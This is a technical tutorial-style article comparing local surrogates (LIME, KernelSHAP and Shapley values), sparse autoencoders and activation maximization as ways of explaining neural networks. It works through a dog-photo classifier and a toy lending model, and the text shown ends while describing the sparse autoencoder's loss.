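# Local surrogates, sparse autoencoders and activation maximization: what each explains about a neural network

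## Three questions to ask of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable constants, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes in a photo as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label it can assign, such as "dog" or "teapot". A training procedure, not a person, sets the parameters by adjusting them over many labelled photos until the right label usually gets the highest score. Engineers can therefore read every parameter of the finished network and still not know why a photo scored high for "dog". Research on interpretability, or explainable AI (XAI), tries to provide such explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines it as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs.

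Local surrogates, sparse autoencoders and activation maximization explain different things about a neural network. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and KernelSHAP (a way of estimating SHapley Additive exPlanations) divide one prediction among the parts of one input. Both fit a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the network's outputs on altered copies of that input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the numbers inside one layer as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Activation maximization searches for an input that makes the activation of a chosen part of the network as high as possible.

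### Layers, activations and units

A network computes in stages called layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as a chain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. The input is a₀ = x, and each layer l applies its own function to the previous layer's result, aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁). The last layer's result is the output. The vectors a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations. They change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

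A classifier that reads colour photos of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 numbers as input. A middle layer might have a few hundred channels, each applying one small pattern detector at every position in the image, and the last layer might have 1,000 label scores. A unit is any single neuron, channel or output, such as the "dog" score. With full access to the network, researchers can read any activation, overwrite it, and run the remaining layers on the altered value. They can also compute gradients, which give the rate at which a chosen activation changes with each input number.

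The word "feature" causes confusion in this literature because it has several meanings. In work on attribution, it means a part of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a token (a word or piece of a word) in text, the examples Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) give in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. In work on vision networks, it often means the pattern to which a neuron or channel responds, so the image that activation maximization produces is called a "feature visualization". In work on SAEs, it means an entry in the SAE's code, which *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) adopts as the technical sense. Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a layer's representation and leave it to experiment whether that subspace means anything to people. Using separate terms avoids this confusion. An *input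 feature* is a part of the input that receives a score, a *unit* belongs to the network under study, and a *latent* is one entry in an SAE's code, with its own activation and its own direction in the layer's activation space.

Units exist whether or not anyone studies the network, while latents come from training an SAE on the network's activations. Researchers look beyond neurons because many are polysemantic, which means, as Barez and colleagues explain, that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. If each latent merely copied a neuron, the SAE would be unnecessary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on SAEs for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, tested this by taking a random subset of latents from an SAE with about a million of them and correlating each one's activations with those of every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron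 had a correlation above 0.3. This is good evidence that latents are not just copies of neurons, but it leaves open whether the network itself uses them.

### One photo of a dog

Suppose the classifier gives a high "dog" score to a photo of a terrier in a red harness on a beach. Which parts of the photo raised that score? Which reusable components make up the activations of the tenth layer? What input does channel 117 in that layer respond to most? Local surrogates address the first question, sparse autoencoders the second, and activation maximization the third.

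| Family | What its answer claims | Scope | Access it needs | Data it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP | These regions of this photo raised or lowered the "dog" score by these amounts | One prediction for one input | Outputs only | The photo, altered copies of it, and whatever fills the removed regions |
| Sparse autoencoder | The layer's activations are close to sums of a few directions from this dictionary | A dataset for the dictionary, one input for each code | The layer's activations | A large sample of inputs, run through the network |
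| Activation maximization | This input drives the unit higher than the others tried | One unit, across the inputs searched | Usually gradients | None in the plainest version; a dataset if the search is among real inputs |

A local surrogate explains a single number, the "dog" score of the terrier photo. It produces an attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe as a vector φ(f, x) with one entry per input feature, dividing credit or blame for the prediction f(x) among them. For photos, the input features are usually superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels. LIME "removes" a patch by painting it a neutral colour such as black, according to Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*. Because the procedure needs only the model's outputs, it works just as well on a model available only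 through a company's interface. But somebody has to decide what the photo would look like without the harness. They could black out the patch, blur it or replace it with a patch from another beach photo, and the scores can change with the choice. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and that a heatmap needs to come with a statement of them.

An SAE explains a layer, and its training doesn't use the "dog" score. For each photo, it approximates the layer's activation vector as a weighted sum, a ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, cᵢ is that latent's activation, and nearly all the cᵢ are zero. The directions form the dictionary and the weights form the code. The latents come without names, so somebody has to inspect the inputs that activate latent i, or synthesise one, before calling it "wet fur". *A Distributional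 View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that understanding an SAE's latents typically takes feature visualization, so activation maximization is often used to interpret SAEs. The directions an SAE can learn also depend on its training data. An SAE trained on activations from holiday snapshots has no examples from which to learn a direction for X-ray artefacts.

Activation maximization explains a unit and doesn't need a particular photo. It looks for the input x that maximizes aᵤ(x), the activation of unit u. Schwalbe and Finzel list picking, search and optimization as ways to find such an input. Picking the real images that activate the unit most requires a dataset and the unit's activations, while optimization normally follows gradients to build a new image. If the unit is the "dog" output, the result is an image with an extreme "dog" score, and it may look nothing like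 the terrier.

Suppose that all three methods have been applied to the classifier. LIME gives the harness the highest score in the photo. The SAE's code for the photo contains a latent that people have labelled "straps". The synthetic image for channel 117 is a tangle of red bands. Even together, these results don't show that channel 117 detects the harness, that the "straps" latent passes this information on, or that the network uses it to classify the photo as a dog. The attribution contains no information about the tenth layer. The SAE's code would be the same if every later layer ignored straps. The red bands show what pushes channel 117 to its maximum, but the terrier photo may have left that channel close to zero. To connect the results, a researcher would have to change the "straps" latent while the network runs and see how the "dog" score responds.

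### Why the usual sortings fit badly

Most surveys sort explanation methods along a few standard axes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, uses three independent ones: stage, type and scope. Stage separates models that are understandable by design from methods that explain a model after training. Type separates model-agnostic methods, which use only inputs and outputs, from model-specific ones, which use gradients, activations or the architecture. Scope separates local explanations of one case from global explanations of behaviour across a population. All the methods in the table above explain a model after training, so they do not differ in stage.

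SAEs are hard to classify by scope. The dictionary is the same for every photo in the dataset, while the code describes one photo, so a single trained SAE is partly global and partly local. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), another survey, accepts that some methods explain both global behaviour and single instances. That is reasonable, but it means that scope does little to distinguish methods.

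Activation maximization is hard to classify for a different reason. Schwalbe and Finzel class feature visualization as global, and they define a global explanation as one that holds over the whole valid input space. But an image that activates a unit very strongly may be a poor guide to the inputs that activate it moderately, as most inputs do. "Global" here seems to mean only that the explanation isn't about a particular photo.

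Dividing methods by the access they need works somewhat better, since LIME and KernelSHAP clearly count as model-agnostic. An SAE needs only one layer's activations, which would put it in the hybrid class that Schwalbe and Finzel add between the two standard ones. How activation maximization is classified depends on the version, because picking real images requires less access than following gradients.

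Taxonomies also disagree with one another. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 and found four ways of building a taxonomy: by how a method works, by what kind of result it gives, by conceptual dimensions such as scope, and by a mixture of these. LIME appears as a surrogate model in one paper, as "explanation by simplification" in another and as feature importance in a third. The first two labels mean the same thing, but the third reflects a real disagreement, because LIME both builds a surrogate and reports importance scores, and a taxonomy with mutually exclusive categories cannot record both.

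*Explaining Explanations* (2018) offers an older division that comes closer to what is needed, separating methods that explain how a network processes data from methods that explain how it represents data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) phrases the same split as two questions, why a particular input leads to a particular output and what information the network contains, and places LIME under processing. SAEs and activation maximization both fall under representation, so this split doesn't distinguish them. Schwalbe and Finzel divide representation further into layers, units and vectors in activation space, which is enough to tell the two apart. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also classifies explanations by what they explain, with separate categories for learned representations, individual predictions, general model behaviour and explanations by representative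 examples.

It makes sense to sort explanations by object before technique because, as Zhang and colleagues show, researchers use the same few techniques to explain different objects. For example, they have used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit, to score input features, training examples and neurons. The mathematics barely changes, but a score for a neuron explains something different from a score for a patch of beach in an image.

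### Four claims an explanation can make

Two explanations of the same object can claim very different amounts about it. Saying that the "straps" latent was active on most of the harness photos in a collection is a description, which we can check against that collection. Saying that it will also be active on untested harness photos, perhaps with a cat in the harness, is a prediction of behaviour on new inputs. Saying that the "dog" score falls when someone sets the latent to zero is a claim about causation inside the model. A claim about causation in the world concerns animals and harnesses rather than the network.

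Barez and colleagues would accept that a neuron in a language model corresponds to a concept such as "blue" if its activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs, stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when researchers manipulate it. Researchers can establish the first two conditions by observation, but the third requires an experiment on the network.

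Joshi and colleagues make this stricter with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on the next. Description belongs to the first rung, and so does prediction, at least while new inputs resemble the old ones. A latent's label can predict very well when the latent will be active on unseen text, but this does not confirm that the latent has any effect. Showing causation inside the model requires at least an intervention. If zeroing the "straps" latent lowers the "dog" score, the latent affects the score under the conditions tested, but the experiment does not show that this is the only mechanism, because other routes to a high score may exist.

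These distinctions matter because the claims don't usually hold or fail together. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where simple classifiers detect a concept in a layer's activations with high accuracy, but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That share depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which the study matched to rungs of the ladder, so it reflects loose wording at least as much as wrong results.

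Local surrogates intervene on the network's input, for example by painting over the harness and running the network again. Their attributions therefore rest on experiments, but those experiments relate the input to the output without examining anything in between. Barez and colleagues accordingly count LIME and SHAP as methods that identify which inputs matter, and reserve "mechanistic" for work that both studies a model's internals and supports causal claims about them.

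Attributions are further still from showing what causes what in the world. A harness may raise a network's "dog" score for a photo of a terrier, but taking the harness off doesn't make the terrier any less of a dog. Nobody is likely to get this wrong with photos, but the mistake is easier to make with a lender's model. Suppose an attribution shows that a recent change of address lowered an applicant's score. That may accurately describe the model, but it doesn't follow that the applicant would have been more likely to repay if they hadn't moved. Their job and rent might also have been different, and the attribution holds no information about how those would have changed. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state and which hold even more rarely. They count confusing attribution with causation among the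 major sources of misinterpretation where the stakes are high.

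## How LIME and KernelSHAP explain a single prediction

LIME and KernelSHAP both use a weighted sum as their local surrogate, and its coefficients are the attribution scores of the input features. The methods differ mainly in how much each altered copy of the input counts when fitting the surrogate, and this difference alone can double a feature's score.

### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which works in five steps:

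1. Choose the parts of the input that will receive scores. In a photo these are usually superpixels, and in a text they are the distinct words. They needn't match what the network reads. A text network may turn words into long vectors of numbers, but the explanation still lists words.
2. Sample masks. Each mask has a 1 for every part to keep and a 0 for every part to remove. LIME draws the number of parts to keep at random, and then draws the parts themselves.
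3. Query the model. For each mask, build the altered copy, run the network on it and record the score of the label in question. A different label needs a separate explanation.
4. Weight each copy by its proximity to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the kernel, the rule that turns distances into weights.
5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded scores, allowing at most K coefficients to differ from zero.

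LIME picks the g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the sum over sampled masks of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², and f(z) means the network's output on the copy made with mask z. The first term penalizes differences between g and the network, especially on copies close to the original. The second penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω infinite when g has more than K non-zero coefficients, so an explanation can use at most K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they select parts with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of the selected parts by ordinary least squares.

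The number of samples mainly affects how long an explanation takes and how noisy it is. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest (a model that pools many decision trees), and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. A smaller K gives the reader less to take in but may leave out parts that matter. The kernel width changes what the coefficients mean.

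For example, suppose a lender's model gives 2 points for a long tenancy (z₁) and 4 points if the applicant has both a job (z₂) and a guarantor (z₃), so that f(z) = 2z₁ + 4z₂z₃. An applicant with all three has z = (1,1,1) and scores 6. Assume also that K is at least 3, g has an intercept, and a copy's distance from the original grows with the number of parts removed.

If the kernel is very narrow, almost all the weight falls on the original and the three copies that lack just one part. Their scores are f(1,1,1) = 6, f(0,1,1) = 4, f(1,0,1) = 2 and f(1,1,0) = 2. Removing the tenancy lowers the score by 2 points, and removing either the job or the guarantor lowers it by 4. A linear model with an intercept has four parameters here, so it can match these four scores exactly. Its coefficients are (2, 4, 4), and its intercept is 6 − (2 + 4 + 4) = −4.

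If the kernel is so wide that all eight masks count equally, least squares gives coefficients of (2, 2, 2) and an intercept of −1. The job's score has halved, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed. The surrogate also outputs 5 for the actual application, where the model outputs 6. Ribeiro and colleagues write g without an intercept, which changes the coefficients too. The narrow kernel then gives roughly (0.67, 2.67, 2.67).

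### The Shapley value

KernelSHAP avoids the choice of kernel width by fixing in advance the properties that the scores should have. These properties come from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how players who cooperate should divide a joint payoff. In KernelSHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. A value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are present.

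Start with nothing present and add the input features one at a time, in some order. Note how much the output changes when input feature i arrives. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders. With d input features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that lacks i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

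In the lending example, the three input features can be added in six orders. The tenancy adds 2 points in all of them, so φ₁ = 2. The job adds 4 points if the guarantor has already been added and nothing otherwise. The guarantor comes before the job in three of the six orders, so φ₂ = (3 × 4 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 2, and the same reasoning gives φ₃ = 2 for the guarantor. The Shapley values are (2, 2, 2), which add up to 6.

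Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, state as follows:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole payoff.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set of other players get the same score.
- Dummy player: a player who never changes the payoff gets zero.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two.

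The lending model also shows why these axioms allow only one attribution. Linearity lets us split it into two games, with values 2z₁ and 4z₂z₃. In the first, the job and guarantor are dummies, so efficiency gives the tenancy all 2 points. In the second, the tenancy is the dummy and the other two are interchangeable, so they get 2 points each. As Sarpong and Commey explain, every value function that starts at zero is a weighted sum of games like these, in which the value is zero unless every member of a certain group is present, so the same argument works for any model.

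Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from three properties. Local accuracy means that the surrogate matches the model on the original input. Missingness means that an absent input feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. They conclude that any additive attribution that differs from the Shapley value breaks local accuracy or consistency. This holds only if the surrogate's intercept equals the model's output with every input feature removed. If the intercept is free, the narrow-kernel answer in the lending example, (2, 4, 4) with an intercept of −4, also satisfies all three properties.

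Li, Yu and Low (2026) point out in *Adalina* that some applications do not need the efficiency axiom. Without it, a family of scores satisfies the remaining axioms, including the Banzhaf value, which weights every combination of the other players equally. The wide-kernel LIME coefficients above are Banzhaf values. They equal the Shapley values in this example only because no bonus in the model depends on more than two input features.

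### KernelSHAP as a regression

Computing Shapley values directly takes 2ᵈ evaluations of the value function, one for each mask. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 input features. KernelSHAP replaces the average over orders with a regression of the kind LIME uses. It looks for the φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_d that minimize

Σ k(z) · (v(z) − φ₀ − φ₁z₁ − … − φ_d z_d)²,

where v(z) is the output under mask z, and the sum covers all masks except the two that keep nothing or everything. If a mask keeps s of the d input features, its weight is

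k(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)],

where C(d, s) is the number of masks that keep exactly s. For s = 0 and s = d the formula divides by zero, so the two extreme masks have infinite weight. Lundberg and Lee treat them as two hard constraints instead: φ₀ must equal the output with everything removed, and φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_d must equal the output for the original input.

Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP gives a nearly empty copy as much weight as a nearly intact one. With ten input features, a mask that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a mask that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. KernelSHAP is local in that it explains one input, but its neighbourhood includes a copy with every feature removed.

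Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit Charnes and colleagues (1988) with the proof that the regression returns an average over orders. The axioms help explain why it does. With any weights that depend only on how many input features a mask keeps, the constraints ensure efficiency, equal treatment of equally large masks ensures symmetry, and linearity follows because least-squares coefficients are linear in the numbers being fitted. Only the dummy axiom requires KernelSHAP's particular weights.

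With three input features, the formula gives each of the six intermediate masks the same weight, 1/3, and the regression on the lending model returns (2, 2, 2). If masks that keep two input features counted twice as much as masks that keep one, the regression would return about (1.56, 2.22, 2.22). The coefficient for the tenancy would fall by 0.44 points because of a bonus that doesn't depend on it.

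The two surrogates make different errors:

| Mask (tenancy, job, guarantor) | Model's score | LIME surrogate, narrow kernel | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1,1,0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (1,0,1) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0,1,1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| (1,1,1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The LIME surrogate is right on six of the eight masks and the KernelSHAP surrogate on only four, even though KernelSHAP's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. KernelSHAP can therefore fit the model poorly and still give the correct Shapley values. Close imitation of the model is a sensible standard for LIME, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits its samples.

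LIME with a narrow kernel shows how much the score would fall if the applicant lost one thing and kept everything else. Losing either the job or the guarantor would lower the score by 4 points. These drops can't be added together, because losing both would also lower it by 4. The Shapley values divide the 6 points among the three things that earned them. The job's share is 2 points, although losing the job would lower the score by 4 if there is a guarantor and by 0 if there isn't. An applicant who is worried about redundancy needs the LIME result, whereas an auditor who wants to account for the whole score without counting anything twice needs the Shapley values.

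All of this assumes that the regression covers every mask. With 30 input features there are about a billion masks, so in practice KernelSHAP samples them. In the lending example, the KernelSHAP surrogate is off by 2 on four masks, and these errors balance exactly across the full set. If only the mask (1,1,0) is left out, the regression gives (2.5, 2.5, 1) instead of (2, 2, 2). The scores still sum to 6 because the constraint guarantees it, so a correct total doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

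Mayer and Wüthrich prove that the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. They also derive a formula for the size of the error, and in a test with four input features the formula was accurate at 256 samples. Additive models are an exception, because their estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different masks to determine the coefficients. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *SIM-Shapley* that with a very small sample the equations can become singular, meaning that they have no unique solution.

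### What it means for an input feature to be absent

So far "absent" has meant zero, which suits a model whose inputs are all yes-or-no answers. Most inputs have no natural empty value, and the result depends on the value that replaces a removed input. Suppose the lender replaces a removed guarantor answer with "yes", because most applicants have a guarantor. The job then adds its 4 points even when the guarantor answer is removed, and the Shapley values become (2, 4, 0), which still add up to 6.

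Sarpong and Commey distinguish three common value functions. A single-reference value function replaces each removed feature with one fixed value. An interventional one replaces the removed features with values from other cases in the data, regardless of the remaining features, and averages the model's outputs. A conditional one also averages, but only over values consistent with the remaining features. For example, if the job title is removed but the salary remains, the replacement job titles must come from people who earn that salary. The interventional and conditional versions agree in general only if the input features are statistically independent.

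A second toy model shows how the interventional and conditional value functions can differ. It gives 4 points for having a job and ignores payslips. In the data, half the applicants have a job, and exactly those applicants have payslips. The average score is 2, so the explanation for an applicant with both must account for the 2 points above average. Under the interventional value function, the payslip never changes the output, so the job gets 2 and the payslip gets 0. Under the conditional one, the payslip implies the job, so whichever feature is added first raises the expected score from 2 to 4 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each gets 1, even though the model ignores the payslip.

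Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional expectation, but they approximate it by treating the input features as independent, which produces the interventional version. Their definition and their algorithm therefore measure different quantities when input features are correlated, though both are called SHAP.

Researchers disagree about which version is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as people with a job and no payslip in the earlier example.

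In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) built a function of two input features on data that lie on a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring, because the function's outputs off the ring, where there are no data, cancel the effect. They found this function with an optimization program, so it shows that such cancellation can happen but is not evidence that it is common. The problem matters most to people who average SHAP values over a dataset and drop the columns with low averages. As a simple fix, the paper proposes shuffling each column separately before computing the values, so that the average also covers unrealistic combinations of features.

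The interventional version is better for explaining what a model does with its inputs, because it never credits a feature that the model ignores. However, it relies on the model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. The conditional version is suited to measuring how much information each feature provides about the score. It is harder to compute because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another.

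### Variants, by what they change

Many later methods keep the basic idea of LIME or KernelSHAP and replace one component. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats KernelSHAP as one case of a general method for approximating a function near a point.

MAPLE uses a different neighbourhood. According to Sarpong and Commey, it uses an ensemble of decision trees to measure how similar each training example is to the input, then fits a linear model with the examples weighted by that similarity. Because the neighbours are real cases, MAPLE avoids unrealistic combinations such as a job without a payslip, but which cases count as near now depends on what the trees have learned.

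Anchors uses a rule as the surrogate instead of a sum. It looks for a rule that, when met, keeps the prediction the same with high probability, however the rest of the input varies. If the lender approves anyone with at least 4 points, "has a job and a guarantor" is such a rule, and meeting it guarantees approval. The rule shows the interaction between the two features directly, whereas a sum has to divide it between their separate scores. But the rule does not score each feature, so it cannot show that a long tenancy also helped.

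A third group keeps the Shapley value and improves the estimator. The oldest approach averages over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this works well for small or nearly linear models, while regression is much more accurate for non-linear ones. Paired sampling is a simple way to improve either approach. Whenever the sample includes a mask, it also includes the complement, which keeps what the mask removed. In the lending example, leaving out (1,1,0) distorted the scores. If the sample also leaves out its complement (0,0,1), the regression again returns (2, 2, 2). Similarly, each order can be paired with its reverse. Adding tenancy, job and guarantor in that order gives contributions of 2, 0 and 4, the reverse order gives 2, 4 and 0, and the average is again (2, 2, 2). Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired sampling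 is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two input features.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why pairing helps in general. Any value function splits into an even part, which is the same for a mask and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them. The Shapley value depends only on the odd part, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2, where Sᶜ contains everything that S leaves out. Pairing separates the two parts, so the even part no longer interferes with the fit. Li and colleagues find that pairing doesn't always reduce the error, since each pair uses two queries. For the family of estimators they study, pairing does so if the product of the outputs on a mask and its complement is positive on average.

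LeverageSHAP improves on KernelSHAP but still fits a linear surrogate. PolySHAP also fits terms for pairs or larger groups of input features, then splits each group's coefficient equally among its members. On the lending model, a fit with pair terms recovers the function itself, with a coefficient of 2 for the tenancy and 4 for the job and guarantor together. Splitting the 4 gives (2, 2, 2). However, the number of terms grows quickly. Fumagalli and colleagues introduce OddSHAP, which fits only odd terms and uses decision trees to select the important ones.

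In their benchmark of eight problems, with roughly 100 queries per input feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of eleven estimators, at 1.50. RegressionMSR, which fits decision trees and then corrects the remaining error, came second at 2.62, while LeverageSHAP and PolySHAP both averaged 3.25. OddSHAP had the lowest error on all four problems with 60 or more input features but on none of the four with 30 or fewer, so an older estimator may do just as well for a prediction with 15 features. To reduce computing time, Fan and colleagues update the estimate in small batches, which cut the average time for a local explanation on a bike-rental dataset from 12.6 seconds with KernelSHAP to 8.5.

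Better estimators bring the scores closer to the Shapley values of a given value function, but they don't determine which value function to use. Fan and colleagues, for instance, define their target with conditional distributions but, as in KernelSHAP, replace missing features with values drawn independently of the features that remain.

The methods in the last group gain speed by each specializing in one class of models. TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in time that grows with the number and size of the trees rather than with 2ᵈ. It offers both an interventional value function and one that follows the trees' splits and behaves like a conditional one. Mayer and Wüthrich warn that its results usually differ from KernelSHAP's for this reason, so a gap between the two need not come from sampling error. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee propose Deep SHAP, which computes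 Shapley values for each small component of the network separately and passes the results backwards through the layers. It is fast, but it needs access to the network's internals and treats the links between components as linear, so it is only approximate for most networks.

### Tables, text and images

An attribution can only score the parts of the input that somebody defined beforehand, and redefining them changes the scores. Suppose the lender splits the guarantor column into two, name and signature, and requires both. The 4-point bonus now depends on three entries and is divided equally among them, so the job's Shapley value falls from 2 to about 1.33, although the lender treats the applicant exactly as before. Merging job and guarantor into a single "income security" column would give that column all 4 points.

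Tables have this problem too, even though they come with columns, because somebody chose those columns, often for bookkeeping. If a bank records income in five columns, the explanation splits income's importance across five entries. Ranking single columns by score can then put income below an input feature that matters less but has only one column. Columns are also often strongly correlated, so the choice of value function matters a great deal. However, gaps in a table are easy to fill with real values, since any other row can supply them.

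For text, LIME makes altered copies by removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues represent the text as a bag of words, which records which words occur but not their order, so a zero in the mask removes every occurrence of a word. In the review "a good cast, but not a good film", "good" gets a single score, so the explanation cannot show that it supported the prediction in one place and counted against it in another. Scoring each position separately solves that, but some altered copies will still be odd. Removing "film", for example, leaves the sentence unfinished, although removing "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

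Word scores work best when the fault lies in single words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not been trained on. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The list of words was enough to reveal that the classifier had learned from the message headers. Such a list is much less useful when the error comes from how a network relates a clause to the rest of a sentence.

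Long texts also require more computation. A passage of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ masks. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for text, mentions Partition SHAP. According to its documentation, Partition SHAP needs about M² evaluations for M input features instead of 2ᴹ, or about 10,000 for this passage.

Images have no natural parts, so a segmentation algorithm has to divide them into superpixels. If one superpixel contains both the terrier's harness and some of its fur, no number of samples will separate their effects. Smaller superpixels give more detail but need more queries, and removing any one of them may barely change the network's output. Lundberg and Lee used single pixels for small images of handwritten digits, and ran both LIME and KernelSHAP with 50,000 samples.

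Descriptions of LIME differ on what replaces a removed patch. Ribeiro and colleagues grey it out, Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as using the average of the neighbouring pixels, and Schwalbe and Finzel's survey gives black as an example. Each choice gives a different value function. A network may also respond to a black rectangle on a beach photo as an object with sharp edges. Filling the gap with a generative model makes the copies more plausible, but the scores then depend on what that model generates for a beach.

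Some properties of an image don't belong to any one region. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so scores for the presence or absence of patches cannot explain the label. Testing whether the tone is responsible would require defining it as an input feature and making copies of the photo with and without it.

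## How sparse autoencoders explain a layer's activations

A network that labels sepia photos "retro" must represent the tone somewhere in its activations, even if no single patch of the photo carries it. The simplest place to look is a single neuron, since neurons sometimes respond to just one feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve-detecting neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, and single-feature neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) build on one explanation of why neurons are polysemantic.

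### Superposition

A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the layer represents them separately. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents fur by the direction (0.6, 0.8) and straps by the direction (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so later layers can read either concept without interference from the other. The first neuron is still active for both, so examining the neurons one at a time shows a mixture, although rotating the axes would separate the two concepts completely.

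Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts' directions then have to overlap, and no rotation can separate them. Elhage and colleagues explain why this could work. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, an activation that represents one concept also has a small component along the directions of others, which is called interference. If each concept is rare, overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a non-linear step can filter out much of the interference. This step is usually a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

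Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that had to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the concepts were not sparse, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, as the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons in a large model fit the hypothesis, but they would also appear in a layer that merely rotates its concepts, as in the fur and straps example above.

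### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE tries to recover the overlapping directions from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a code c, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation â:

c = σ(W(a − b) + h)

â = b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_m d_m

W has one row for each of the m latents, b and h are offsets, and σ is a function that leaves most entries of the code at zero. In the standard early design σ is the ReLU, and training minimizes

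‖a − â‖² + λ(|c₁| + |c₂| + … + |c_m|).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes the latents' activations towards zero, and λ sets its weight. Doubling the length of every direction and halving every activation would lower the penalty without changing â. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*).

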